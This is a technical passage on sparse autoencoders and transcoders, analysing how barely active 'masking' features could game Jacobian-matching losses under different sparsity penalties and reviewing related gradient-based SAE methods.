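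Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect the jump, so it would tend to push ε down to zero. The features would then receive no further gradient from p. The output error can keep a feature active if the feature adds to an output that is too small, but the masking features in this example subtract from the output, so both terms push their activations down.

The training gradients suggest how large weights and negative biases could develop together. The Jacobian term can lengthen the encoder and decoder of an active feature, but it does not directly affect the bias, which does not appear in the Jacobian. Meanwhile, the sparsity penalty lowers the activation, partly by lowering the bias. This fits the pattern Olah describes, but it does not explain why a feature would stop just short of switching off. Olah does not discuss that question in his note.

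### How wide a region a masking feature can cover

Features can mask a gradient at a single point while contributing little to the output, because a function can be steep at a point without having changed much. But along any straight line, the average slope of a continuous function equals its total change divided by the distance, so a small change can't sustain a steep slope for long. If the combined contribution of some masking features to an output stays between −0.01 and 0.01, it can change by at most 0.02. Its average slope can therefore be as high as 2 over a distance of 0.01, but cannot exceed 0.02 over a distance of 1.

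Several features together could make the contribution zigzag, rising steeply and then falling steeply, but the gradient would have the wrong sign on the way down. JumpReLU features are discontinuous, so they could instead produce a sawtooth that rises steeply and drops instantly, giving the gradient the right sign almost everywhere. Each extra drop would require another active feature, so covering a wide region this way would take many active features.

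For ReLU transcoders, this means that masking can add little to the loss only at repeated points and tight clusters of inputs. A feature that supplies a large gradient across a wide region must also change the output substantially there, which increases the output error if the change is wrong. If the change is right, the feature is helping to reproduce the layer's computation, so it isn't masking anything.

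Language models do process exactly repeated points. Many put the same special token at the start of every text. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the activations at the first position are the same for every text. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs can devote features to this position. In Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, 62 of the features they studied were active almost exclusively there. Their SAEs had no Jacobian term, so this shows only that one condition for masking is present in real data. Shabalin and Piotrowski discard the first two positions of each text when evaluating their replacement models. Doing the same in training would remove this repeated point.

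Text also leaves large gaps between inputs, because only certain vectors correspond to actual words. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) deliberately exploited this kind of freedom in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They trained a small "Facade" network to have large gradients at the first word of a text while giving every possible answer about the same score. They then added its outputs to those of a classifier, based on the language model BERT, that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The merged model gave the same answer as the original on 99% of the reviews, but the first word's average share of the gradient-based importance scores rose from 6% to 68%.

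One of the methods they tested, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from an empty baseline to the actual input. By this measure the first word's share rose only from 3.8% to 4.2%, because the sum of the gradients along a path equals the total change in the output, and the Facade network's output hardly changes. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the share rose to 30%.

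### Directions in which the data do not vary

The inputs on which a masking feature is active only have to be close together along its encoder, and can differ freely in every other direction. In the extreme case, all the data lie on a flat surface, so n · x equals a constant h for every input x, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the surface. A feature with encoder s n and bias ε − s h then has activation ε and adds s d nᵀ to the Jacobian at every input. One feature can supply a large gradient for the whole dataset without breaking the limit on average slopes, because the data do not vary in the direction n.

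*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) used the same idea to disguise a biased classifier. In its example, a hypothetical bank decides on loans using a score with weights of 0.9 for the applicant's gender and 0.1 for income. The bank then adds a third input, the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision. But the gradient now has entries of 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which are far larger in magnitude than the 0.9 for gender.

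Anders and colleagues extended the argument to curved surfaces. If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, then under mild conditions another classifier can give identical outputs on the data and have almost any gradients we choose. After suitable scaling, the mean squared error between its gradients and the chosen ones is at most d/D, which is small if the surface has far fewer dimensions than the space. To build such classifiers, they trained a network to minimize the sum of two squared differences, one between its outputs and the original's and the other between its gradient-based explanations and a chosen target. Jacobian matching uses a loss of the same form, but its target is the original layer's true gradient.

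Real activations sometimes come close to having such directions. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found layers in which a few dimensions have large values that barely change between inputs. The pattern was strong in the protein models ESM3 and AlphaFold3, but in the language model GPT-2 no dimension dominated. A masking feature could cover many inputs if its encoder pointed along a nearly constant dimension and the remaining variation was small compared with ε/s. Nobody has reported such a feature in a transcoder. It would be active on nearly every input, and an L0 penalty would count it in full each time.

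### Similar features with other causes

A dead feature never activates, so it adds nothing to the output or the Jacobian. A masking feature adds a great deal to the Jacobian on the inputs where it is active, but in practice it can be hard to distinguish from a dead feature. If it activates at only one point, it will look dead in any data sample that omits that point, and a tiny decrease in its bias would make it truly dead.

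Simon and colleagues trace many dead features to the same nearly constant dimensions. If μ is the average input, the sum inside the ReLU is

w · x + b = w · (x − μ) + (w · μ + b).

When μ is large, w · μ can be so negative that no input switches the feature on, even if b is zero. In ESM3, subtracting the average from the data before training reduced the share of features that were dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero. In a search for masking features, b alone is a poor guide because a large average input can have the same effect as a very negative bias, so the quantity to check is w · μ + b.

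Some training methods deliberately act on inactive features. Anthropic, for example, adds a small penalty for features that don't fire, which pushes them towards activating and greatly reduces the number of dead features. A masking feature is off on almost all inputs, so this penalty would push it towards activating too, though nobody has reported whether the push is strong enough to matter.

Shrinkage from L1 can also leave an ordinary feature barely active. Suppose a feature with a decoder of length 1 should have activation g. Minimising (a − g)² + λa gives a = g − λ/2, so the penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation that stays above zero. With λ = 0.2, an activation of 5 shrinks to 4.9 and one of 0.11 shrinks to 0.01. The second feature is barely active but still contributes its full matrix to the Jacobian, as a masking feature would.

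We need to look at more than one input to tell a masking feature from an ordinary one. An ordinary feature is strongly active on some inputs and barely active on others, while a masking feature is barely active on nearly every input that activates it. A moderately negative bias isn't in itself a sign of masking, because if Jacobian matching keeps an ordinary feature's slope at the correct value, any shrinkage has to come from its bias.

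Features can also cancel parts of one another's contributions, as Delisle and Tan observed in language models. In the middle layers they studied, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the activation variance. An SAE can reproduce that direction with one aligned feature, or with several partly aligned features whose remaining components cancel. For example, two features with activation 0.625 each and decoders (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) add up to (1, 0), the same output as one feature with activation 1 and decoder (1, 0).

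Unlike masking features, these features are strongly active. The L1 penalty is 1.25 for the pair and 1 for the single feature, so L1 discourages the cancelling solution, whereas the penalty on a barely active feature is close to zero. Delisle and Tan tested the effect of L1 on SAEs for GPT-2 that allow 64 active features per input and ordinarily do not penalise the size of activations. Without an L1 penalty, only 6.4% of the 50 most important features had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. With the strongest L1 penalty they tried, 94.9% did, while the average L0 fell only from 64.00 to 63.47.

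Two features with equal activations at p and opposite decoders, d and −d, could in principle also distort the Jacobian. They cancel in the output at p but add d(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ to the Jacobian. L1 penalizes both activations in full, so a transcoder trained with L1 could get the same gradient with a much smaller penalty from one barely active feature.

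## What the trick costs under different sparsity penalties

Masking features lower the total loss when they reduce the Jacobian term by more than they increase the other terms. They add little output error, so most of the increase comes from the sparsity penalty, and penalties differ widely in how much they add for a barely active feature. In the example with p = (1, 1, 1), the faithful and the masked transcoder have the same Jacobian at p and nearly the same output, so the sparsity penalty determines which has the lower loss there.

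### L1, L0 and the rank of the Jacobian

The table gives the penalties at p when each masking feature has activation ε = 0.01, with the unmasked memorising transcoder for comparison.

| Penalty at p | Faithful | Memorising, unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.76 |
| Tanh, slope 4 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| L0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The masked transcoder's L1 penalty is √3 for the datapoint feature plus a total of 3ε, here 0.03, for the three masking features. This is lower than the faithful transcoder's penalty as long as ε is below about 0.42. The comparison ignores the masked transcoder's output error of 3ε². Raising the datapoint feature's bias removes that error but makes the feature more active, which lowers the limit on ε to about 0.27.

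The masked transcoder has an L0 of 4, however small ε is. Choosing different masking features could not bring the L0 of an exact match below 3, because the layer's Jacobian at p has rank 3 and the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian cannot exceed its L0. So a masked transcoder can at best tie with the faithful one on L0, and the trick depends on the gap between L1 and L0. This argument assumes that the faithful transcoder has no more active features than the rank requires, which is true here but might not be in a layer where several features write in the same output direction.

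A tie is possible, but not with very negative biases. Suppose exactly three features are active at p, c = 0, and the output and the Jacobian both match. The layer's Jacobian maps p to itself, so Σ (wᵢ · p) dᵢ = p. The output is also p, so Σ aᵢ dᵢ = p. Because the Jacobian has rank 3, the three decoders are linearly independent, so the two sums can agree only if aᵢ = wᵢ · p for every feature, which means every bias is zero.

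For example, take three perpendicular unit vectors,

u₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, u₂ = (1, −1, 0)/√2, u₃ = (1, 1, −2)/√6,

and use each of them as both the encoder and the decoder of one feature. At p, the u₁ feature produces the whole output, while the u₂ and u₃ features are on the verge of activating, and a bias of ε switches them on. This rotated transcoder has the right Jacobian, an L0 of 3 and an L1 of only 1.75. But without a negative bias, the u₁ feature also responds to ordinary inputs. Given (0, 1, 0), the rotated transcoder outputs roughly (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the output error on the rest of the data counts heavily against it.

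The rank argument covers exact matches only, and a partial match needs fewer features. A single masking feature,

(−1, −1, −1) · ReLU(⅔(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 2 + ε),

lowers the squared Jacobian error at p from 6 to 2 and brings L0 to 2. If each active feature costs λ and the Jacobian term has weight μ, the total is 2λ + 2μ. That beats both the unmasked datapoint feature (λ + 6μ) and the faithful transcoder (3λ) when μ lies between λ/4 and λ/2, so an L0 penalty does not rule out masking altogether. In this example, though, a gentler datapoint feature does better still without any masking. With half the slope and a bias of −½, it costs λ + 2.25μ and remains off when only one coordinate is non-zero.

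### The tanh penalty

The tanh penalty is

λ Σᵢ tanh(c aᵢ‖dᵢ‖),

where the slope c sets how quickly it levels off. A feature that adds a vector much longer than 1/c costs about λ, as it would under L0. A feature that adds a much shorter vector costs about λc times that length, as it would under an L1 penalty with c times the weight. Anthropic uses c = 4.

With that slope, the penalty on the three masking features rises from 0.03 to 0.12 (for λ = 1), but the penalty on the datapoint feature falls from 1.73 to 1. At ε = 0.01, the masked transcoder's total penalty is 1.88 lower than the faithful one's, compared with 1.24 lower under L1. However, masking reduces the total penalty over a smaller range of activations, with the upper limit falling from about 0.42 to about 0.20. For steeper slopes the limit is roughly 0.8/c, so c = 40 would lower it to 0.02. No finite slope eliminates the range,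 because tanh is almost linear near zero.

These penalty values don't by themselves explain why Olah found that the tanh penalty "helps significantly". The reason may be how hard the penalty pushes on different features during training. At an activation of 0.01 the slope of tanh(4a) is 3.99, and at an activation of 1 it is about 0.005, whereas L1 has a slope of 1 at both. The tanh penalty therefore pushes weak features towards zero, where masking features switch off, and barely affects strong ones. This is a guess, since Olah doesn't give the slope he used or describe how the masking features changed.

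The tanh penalty should also be closer to L0 in a language model than in the toy example. Anthropic scales its data so that the average vector has length √n, where n is the number of dimensions, which gives a length of 64 for n = 4,096. A contribution of 0.20 is then about 0.3% of that length, compared with 12% of the length of p in the example. But a masking feature can stay within the narrower range and still supply the same gradient.

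The tanh penalty is now common in work on transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues combined it with JumpReLU features and found a modestly better trade-off between error and L0 than with the alternatives. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the same combination for vision models. But L1 is still in use. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains transcoders with an L1 penalty weighted by decoder length and calls this typical. If Jacobian matching were added to such a recipe, masking would incur a smaller sparsity penalty than under the alternatives.

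### JumpReLU thresholds

An active JumpReLU feature adds a vector of length at least θ‖d‖, where θ is its learned threshold and d is its decoder vector. The masking features in the example have decoders of length 1, so ε must be at least θ. A threshold of 0.1 would raise the masked transcoder's sparsity penalty to 2.03 under L1 and 2.14 under tanh, still well below 3. To remove this advantage, the threshold would have to exceed the earlier limits of 0.42 for L1 and 0.20 for tanh. Even then, a masking feature could get below the minimum with a short decoder and a long encoder.

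The Jacobian does not capture the jump in a JumpReLU. Anthropic's recipe defines the derivative of a JumpReLU with respect to its input as 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, which is the true derivative everywhere except at the threshold. A feature just above its threshold therefore contributes its full outer product d wᵀ to the Jacobian, but a small change in the input can also make its output jump to zero. The outputs of two layers with the same Jacobian at p can differ by θ‖d‖ a tiny distance away.

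Training a threshold is awkward for the same reason that training on L0 is: a small change to the threshold usually changes nothing. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, solved this by looking at the average loss over many inputs, which does change smoothly. They showed that its derivative with respect to θ is

(E[2θ d · r | z = θ] − λ) p(θ),

where z is the sum inside the feature, r is the remaining output error, and p(θ) is the density of inputs that put z exactly at the threshold. The first term estimates how much the squared error rises when the feature loses an input, and λ is the saving in the L0 penalty. Training raises the threshold where the saving is larger. In practice the method estimates this derivative from inputs that put z within a narrow window around θ.

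The L0 penalty acts only on the threshold, and only when z is inside the window. If the threshold and window width are both 0.001, the window runs from 0.0005 to 0.0015. A masking feature with activation 0.01 then counts in full towards L0, but the penalty provides no gradient to switch it off. The formula also contains no Jacobian error. If the feature's activation drifts down into the window, the threshold will rise past it even if losing the feature ruins the Jacobian match, unless the formula also includes a corresponding estimate for the Jacobian term.

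The settings vary a good deal. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe used to train Google DeepMind's SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU transcoders trained on the open model Qwen3-8B as a baseline. The last column gives the pre-activation penalty, a small penalty that pushes inactive features towards activating.

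| Recipe | Sparsity penalty | Starting threshold | Window width | Weight of pre-activation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | tanh, slope 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | tanh, slope 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Zhuo and colleagues | quadratic L0 | 0.03 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| McDougall and colleagues | quadratic L0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | none mentioned |

(Anthropic's description gives 0.1 as the starting value of the threshold's logarithm, which would make the threshold about 1.1. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who follow the recipe, start from log 0.1, so 0.1 is probably what Anthropic meant.)

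Relative to the data, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's features start with a similar minimum contribution, roughly 0.1% of a typical vector in a model with a few thousand dimensions. The raw thresholds are further apart because McDougall and colleagues scale their vectors to a length of about 1 instead of √n. The windows do differ, with Anthropic's covering all barely active features. Anthropic's recipe lets the estimated gradient reach the encoder and bias as well as the threshold. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, the original method often needs about two billion tokens of training, and L0 hardly moves for the first billion, whereas Anthropic's version responds to the penalty much as an L1 autoencoder does.

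The quadratic penalty weakens the protection that L0 offers. McDougall and colleagues use

λ (2/L0*) (L0 − L0*)²,

where L0* is a target. As written, this also penalises an input that activates fewer features than the target. Memorising p leaves only one feature active there, so adding masking features would lower the penalty until L0 reached L0*. With a target of 4 in the three-coordinate example, the masked transcoder would pay nothing and the faithful one λ/2. Zhuo and colleagues also found that the penalty fades near the target: they aimed for 360 active features and ended with 452.

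McDougall and colleagues add a second penalty on features that fire very often. An aggressive version of this penalty removed every feature that was active on more than 10% of inputs. It would remove a masking feature whose encoder points along a direction in which the data barely vary, since that feature would be active on almost every input, but a masking feature for one repeated point could easily stay below 10%.

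The pre-activation penalty is too weak to disturb masking at a frequently repeated point. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which follows Anthropic's recipe, it is

λ_P Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − zᵢ)‖dᵢ‖,

so on every input where a feature is off, it pushes the bias up with a strength of λ_P‖d‖. At p, the tanh penalty pushes the bias of a barely active feature down with a strength of about 4λ‖d‖. With Anthropic's values of λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶ and λ = 20, the upward push wins on average only if the feature is active on fewer than about one input in 27 million. With Shabalin and Piotrowski's values, the figure is about one in 1.3 million. The first position of a text comes up far more often than that. Early in training the balance is different, because both recipes raise λ gradually from zero.

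### TopK

TopK features have no sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) keep the k largest activations on each input, set the rest to zero, and train mainly on the squared error. The k largest are almost always positive, so nearly every input uses all k slots. An active masking feature takes up one slot whether its activation is 0.01 or 1.

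Under TopK, whether the trick helps depends on k. With k = 4, both the faithful and the masked transcoder fit and neither incurs a penalty, so there is no reason to memorise p. With k = 3, only the faithful transcoder fits, because the masked one has four active features. With k = 2, the faithful transcoder no longer fits. The datapoint feature still gives the right output, and the second slot is free for the single masking feature described earlier, which lowers the Jacobian error from 6 to 2 without adding a sparsity penalty. TopK is therefore most open to masking on inputs where a faithful transcoder would need more than k active features.

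A barely active feature is kept at p only if its activation is among the k largest, so the threshold changes from input to input. Gao and colleagues rank features by activation alone. Unless training also fixes the length of the decoders, lengthening a feature's encoder and shortening its decoder can raise its rank without changing what it adds to the output or the Jacobian. Zhuo and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation by the decoder length before ranking. They also rank the features of all 36 layers together and keep the top 360. The average number kept ranged from 14.36 in layer 16 to 0.90 in the last layer, which leaves little room there for features that hardly affect the output.

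Competition for slots is weaker at the start of training if k starts high. Shabalin and Piotrowski lower k from 256 to 32 during training, and Zhuo and colleagues lower their total from 3,600 to 360. Masking features could form early, but they would have to survive as slots became scarce.

BatchTopK, a popular variant, shares the slots among all the inputs in a training batch. No such batch is available when the transcoder is used later, so each feature gets a fixed threshold. Zhuo and colleagues estimate this threshold by taking the feature's smallest selected activation in each batch and averaging across batches. In their test, the average number of active features fell from 360 in training to 289 in use. A feature that fires only at one repeated point would have the same activation every time, so its threshold would equal that activation, and rounding could determine whether it stays on.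 If it turned off, a Jacobian that matched during training might no longer match in use.

As a precaution unrelated to TopK, Zhuo and colleagues also discard any token whose activation norm is more than 20 times the batch average, in both training and evaluation. Almost all of these are the first token of a text, so discarding them removes the clearest example of an exactly repeated point.

### Penalising contributions to the Jacobian

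Olah's proposed remedy puts a price on the gradient itself. It adds the penalty

ν Σ ‖wᵢ‖‖dᵢ‖, summed over the active features,

where ν sets its weight. Each term is the size of the outer product that the feature contributes to the Jacobian. The penalty needs only the lengths of the encoders and decoders and a record of which features are active, so it is much cheaper to compute than the Jacobian term.

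In the example, each feature of the faithful transcoder contributes 1, for a total of 3. In the masked transcoder, the datapoint feature contributes √3 × √3 = 3 and the three masking features add √2 each, for a total of 7.24 regardless of ε. Under L1, the penalty gives the faithful transcoder the lower total loss once ν exceeds about 0.29λ. Under the tanh penalty with slope 4, ν has to exceed about 0.44λ, because memorisation reduces the tanh penalty more than it reduces the L1 penalty.

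In this example, the faithful transcoder has the lowest penalty possible for any transcoder that matches the Jacobian exactly. The lower bound is the nuclear norm of the Jacobian, the sum of its singular values. A single outer product d wᵀ has nuclear norm ‖d‖‖w‖, and the nuclear norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the nuclear norms, so the total contribution of the features is at least the nuclear norm of the matrix they add up to. The layer's Jacobian at p has three singular values of 1, so the bound is 3. The masked transcoder's penalty is more than twice that because its features largely cancel one another.

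Like the faithful transcoder, the rotated transcoder with the encoders u₁, u₂ and u₃ reaches the limit, with a penalty of exactly 3, although one of its features produces the whole output at p. The outer products of any three perpendicular unit vectors in these coordinates add up to the identity matrix, so there are infinitely many such sets. The penalty discourages features from cancelling one another's gradients, but it doesn't distinguish the set the layer uses from other non-cancelling sets. At p, the L1 and tanh penalties are lower for the rotated transcoder than for the faithful one, and only the rotated transcoder's errors on other inputs count against it.

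The penalty also shrinks correct gradients, much as L1 shrinks activations. If we consider one input by itself and let the transcoder's Jacobian be any matrix, minimising

μ‖J_MLP − J‖²_F + ν × (nuclear norm of J)

lowers every singular value of the layer's Jacobian by ν/(2μ), and sets those smaller than this to zero. In Olah's picture of superposition, this might even help. The ten-neuron example had one meaningful singular value of 11 and nine artefacts of 1. With ν = 2μ, the best Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and none of the artefacts, and a single feature can supply it.

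Nobody appears to have published a test of the remedy. Olah suggests it without reporting any experiment, and Shabalin and Piotrowski use the same outer products only to evaluate transcoders that are already trained. *DREG* (2026) proposes a related penalty for ordinary networks. The penalty combines the derivative of each unit's activation function with the length of its row of weights. It treats each layer separately instead of multiplying a unit's input and output weights, so its results would not show how Olah's version affects a transcoder.

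## Gradient terms in sparse autoencoder training

SAE training can also use gradient terms, though usually not to match a Jacobian. Whether a barely active feature could exploit these terms depends on which gradient the method uses and whether a larger gradient lowers the loss.

### Matching an SAE's own Jacobian

A perfect SAE would return its input unchanged. The Jacobian of that function is the identity matrix, so Jacobian matching would give an SAE the same target for every input and every model.

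A sparse SAE can't get close to that target. All the singular values of the identity are 1, so the ceiling that Shabalin and Piotrowski use for transcoders becomes √(L0/n), where n is the number of dimensions. Activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so with 50 active features the best possible cosine similarity is √(50/2304), or about 0.15. This low ceiling is not a flaw in the SAE, because a sparse description of an input that combines 50 concepts should respond to changes in those 50 and ignore the other directions.

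Many barely active features could raise the similarity to 1. In a hand-built example, the encoders and decoders of the 50 active features are perpendicular unit vectors. The input has length 48 (Anthropic's scaling for 2,304 dimensions) and activates all 50 equally, so each activation is 6.79. We add one feature for each of the 2,254 remaining perpendicular directions, each with a bias of 0.001. The input has no component in those directions, so each new feature has an activation of only 0.001, but together they complete the identity matrix.

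| | 50 features | With 2,254 barely active features added |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the identity | 0.15 | 1 |
| L1 | 339 | 342 |
| Tanh penalty, slope 4 | 50 | 59 |
| L0 | 50 | 2,304 |

L1 rises by less than 1%, while L0 rises 46-fold. A TopK SAE with k = 50 would exclude the extra features, and in practice its active features are not this weak. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that the selection cutoff in public TopK SAEs for small Pythia language models was 6% to 15% of the highest score at the same position. The added features in the example have 0.015% of the activation of the others.

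These added features would cause errors on other inputs, because each one is active whenever the input has a positive component along its direction. Large weights and very negative biases can prevent this. For a repeated point p and a missing direction u, take two features with decoders u and −u and encoders

M p̂ + u/2 and M p̂ − u/2,

where p̂ is the unit vector along p and M is a large number. Choose the biases so that both features have activation ε at p. Their outputs cancel there, but their outer products add up to u uᵀ, which is exactly what the Jacobian lacks in that direction. With M = 10, both features are off for every input of the same length that is more than about 6 degrees away from p.

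Covering all 2,254 directions at a single point takes 4,508 features, more than a quarter of a 16,384-feature dictionary. A partial match that raises the similarity from 0.15 to 0.5 would take 1,052 features.

As in a transcoder, one weak feature could serve every input in a direction where the data barely vary. In an SAE, this need not be a masking feature, because its output can be exactly right. If the data's component along u always lies between −h and h, a feature with encoder and decoder u and bias h outputs that component plus h. The SAE's constant c removes the extra h, so the reconstruction along u is exact, and the feature adds at most 2h to L1. But an SAE full of such features would no longer be sparse.

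### Using the language model's gradients

Other methods use gradients of the language model itself, which the SAE's features cannot change. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) averages the Jacobian from one layer to the final layer over 1,000 prompts before training the SAE. It then keeps only the 1,536 directions in Gemma 2 2B to which the final layer responds most strongly. Masking gradients would give the SAE no advantage, because the averaged Jacobian stays fixed throughout training.

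Their SAE design also makes it harder for masking features to form. They point out that in an ordinary TopK SAE, a feature with a long encoder vector or a high bias can be selected no matter how poorly it matches the input. Their features use one unit vector for both detection and reconstruction and have no individual biases, so no feature can acquire a long encoder vector and a very negative bias of its own.

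Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, use gradients to choose which features are active. Their starting point is that reconstruction errors of the same size can matter very differently. In GPT-2, the effect of a disturbance on the model's prediction loss varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. Their gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that ranks features by

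zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · g|.

Here zᵢ is the encoder's score for feature i, g is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activations, and β is a weight. The k features with the highest totals keep zᵢ as their activation. The product zᵢ |dᵢ · g| estimates how much the model's loss would change if feature i were removed. Training still minimises only the reconstruction error, because Olmo and colleagues found that adding gradients to the training loss tends to be unstable and compute-intensive.

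A masking feature would rank low because the formula multiplies the gradient by the feature's activation, which is small. The length of its encoder accounts for its large contribution to the SAE's Jacobian, but affects the score only through the activation zᵢ. Olmo and colleagues set β to 10⁵, and the average size of dᵢ · g was between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. If dᵢ · g is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, a feature with activation 1 scores 3.5 and one with activation 0.01 scores 0.035. To score as high as the stronger feature, the weaker one would need a decoder direction with about 140 times the usual effect on the loss.

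On GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK SAEs and disturbed the model's predictions slightly less. With 32 active features per input, 34% of gradient SAE features were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. The largest difference was in steering, which means adding a feature's decoder vector to the activations to change the model's output. Steering with gradient SAE features raised the probability of their associated tokens by over five times as much, on average, as steering with TopK features. This was mainly because fewer gradient SAE features had no effect. The strongest features of both kinds had similar effects. Human raters found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

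The ranking can still distort what the SAE learns, though not through masking. A feature ranks higher when its decoder turns towards a direction that strongly affects the loss. In the gradient SAEs, the decoders with the closest neighbours had an average effect of 2.86 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ for the most isolated ones. The gap was much smaller for TopK (2.37 × 10⁻⁵ against 2.19 × 10⁻⁵). So features seem to cluster in influential directions, but Olmo and colleagues leave open whether this produces more near-duplicates. They also warn that a model's response may be nearly flat around its usual activations, so the gradient could be small even if the response is large further away.

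### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reverse the incentive by penalising large derivatives. They want each feature of an MLP layer's output to depend on only a few features of its input, so that people can follow the computation. They therefore train two TopK SAEs together, one on the layer's inputs and one on its outputs.

The two SAEs turn the layer into a function from input features to output features. The input SAE's decoder converts feature activations into a vector, the MLP processes it, and the output SAE's encoder converts the result back into feature activations. Training minimises

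‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|,

where J is the Jacobian of this function and x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions of the layer's input x and output y, up to constant factors in the error terms.

With 32,000 features in each SAE, the full matrix would have about a billion entries. But only k features are active on each side, so at most k² entries are non-zero, or 1,024 for k = 32. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula that needs only three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) cites this modest training time when it recommends the same kind of penalty for other large models.

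On Pythia language models, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries, with only a slight loss in reconstruction quality when λ was about 0.5 to 1. Automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. One of the strongest connections in Pythia-410M links two features that both activate just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't".

Masking features increase this penalty. Entry (i, j) is the product of output feature i's encoder vector, the MLP's Jacobian and input feature j's decoder vector, and it does not include either feature's activation. Lengthening the output feature's encoder vector therefore raises the penalty even if the feature is barely active.

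Training could shrink the derivatives without making the computation any simpler, by shortening the output SAE's encoder vectors and lengthening its decoder vectors. The same rescaling lowers an unweighted L1 penalty. Farnik and colleagues prevent it by rescaling every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step, so that shrinking the encoder would also shrink the reconstruction.

They also checked whether the Jacobian had really become sparser or only smaller. Uniform shrinking lowers every measure of size by the same factor, whereas removing most entries leaves the largest ones intact. Four entries are enough to show the difference:

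| Entries | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean length | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The results in Pythia-70M mostly matched the last row. The Jacobian became slightly smaller overall, but most of the change was a real increase in sparsity. The Jacobian SAEs also did better when both Jacobians were scaled to the same total size.

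Farnik and colleagues also found much sparser Jacobians in trained language models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that the sparsity reflects something the models learned. This result is less secure because they measured sparsity by counting the Jacobian entries above fixed thresholds, and a layer with weaker responses would also have fewer such entries.

A small derivative is useful evidence only if larger changes also have little effect. To test this, Farnik and colleagues lowered input features by 1, a large change given a median activation of 2.5. In 97.7% of cases the derivative almost exactly predicted how much the output feature changed. In a sample of 10,000 connections, 88% were linear.

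Most of the exceptions were the reverse of masking, but in about 2% of cases the derivative was near zero and the output feature still changed a lot, typically because the input feature was close to a point where the output jumps. A penalty on derivatives is unaffected by such jumps. Farnik and colleagues do not report that training exploited them. Linear connections were more common in Jacobian SAEs than in ordinary ones.

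These results are also the closest available evidence on Olah's proposed remedy, a penalty on each feature's contribution to the Jacobian. They show that training on language models can include an L1 penalty on derivatives without much damage to reconstruction. But Farnik and colleagues penalised connections between two SAEs and did not require the Jacobian to match anything, so they did not test whether Olah's penalty stops masking.

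### What SCALAR measured

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Jacobian SAEs produce simpler connections. Its benchmark ranks the connections between two SAEs by importance, keeps only the strongest, and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original. The score is the area under the curve of this change plotted against the number of connections kept, so a low score means that a few connections are enough to preserve the predictions. Shrinking all the derivatives by rescaling features would not improve the score, because it would not change the predictions.

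They used a language model with four layers and 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare, and chose the best non-zero λ separately for each layer.

| Layer | TopK score | Jacobian SAE score | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 6,860 | 602% worse |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% better |
| 2 | 156,900 | 141,600 | 9.6% better |
| 3 | 134,700 | 153,600 | 14.1% worse |

Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.54%, based on the sum over layers. However, the scores in the table add up to about 348,000 for TopK SAEs and 344,000 for Jacobian SAEs, an improvement of about 1%. The Jacobian SAEs did better in two of the four layers. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that they may have missed the best λ for the other two, or that those layers are harder to simplify.

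The score also counts reconstruction errors, which grow as the penalty gets stronger. A second version of the score leaves most of them out by comparing the pruned model with one that contains both complete SAEs. With the strongest penalty tested, this version fell from 102,700 to 9,500 in layer 2, while the main score rose from 156,900 to 402,700. The penalty concentrated layer 2's computation in fewer connections, but the SAEs approximated the model much less accurately. In layer 3, even the second version got worse.

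### When masking pays

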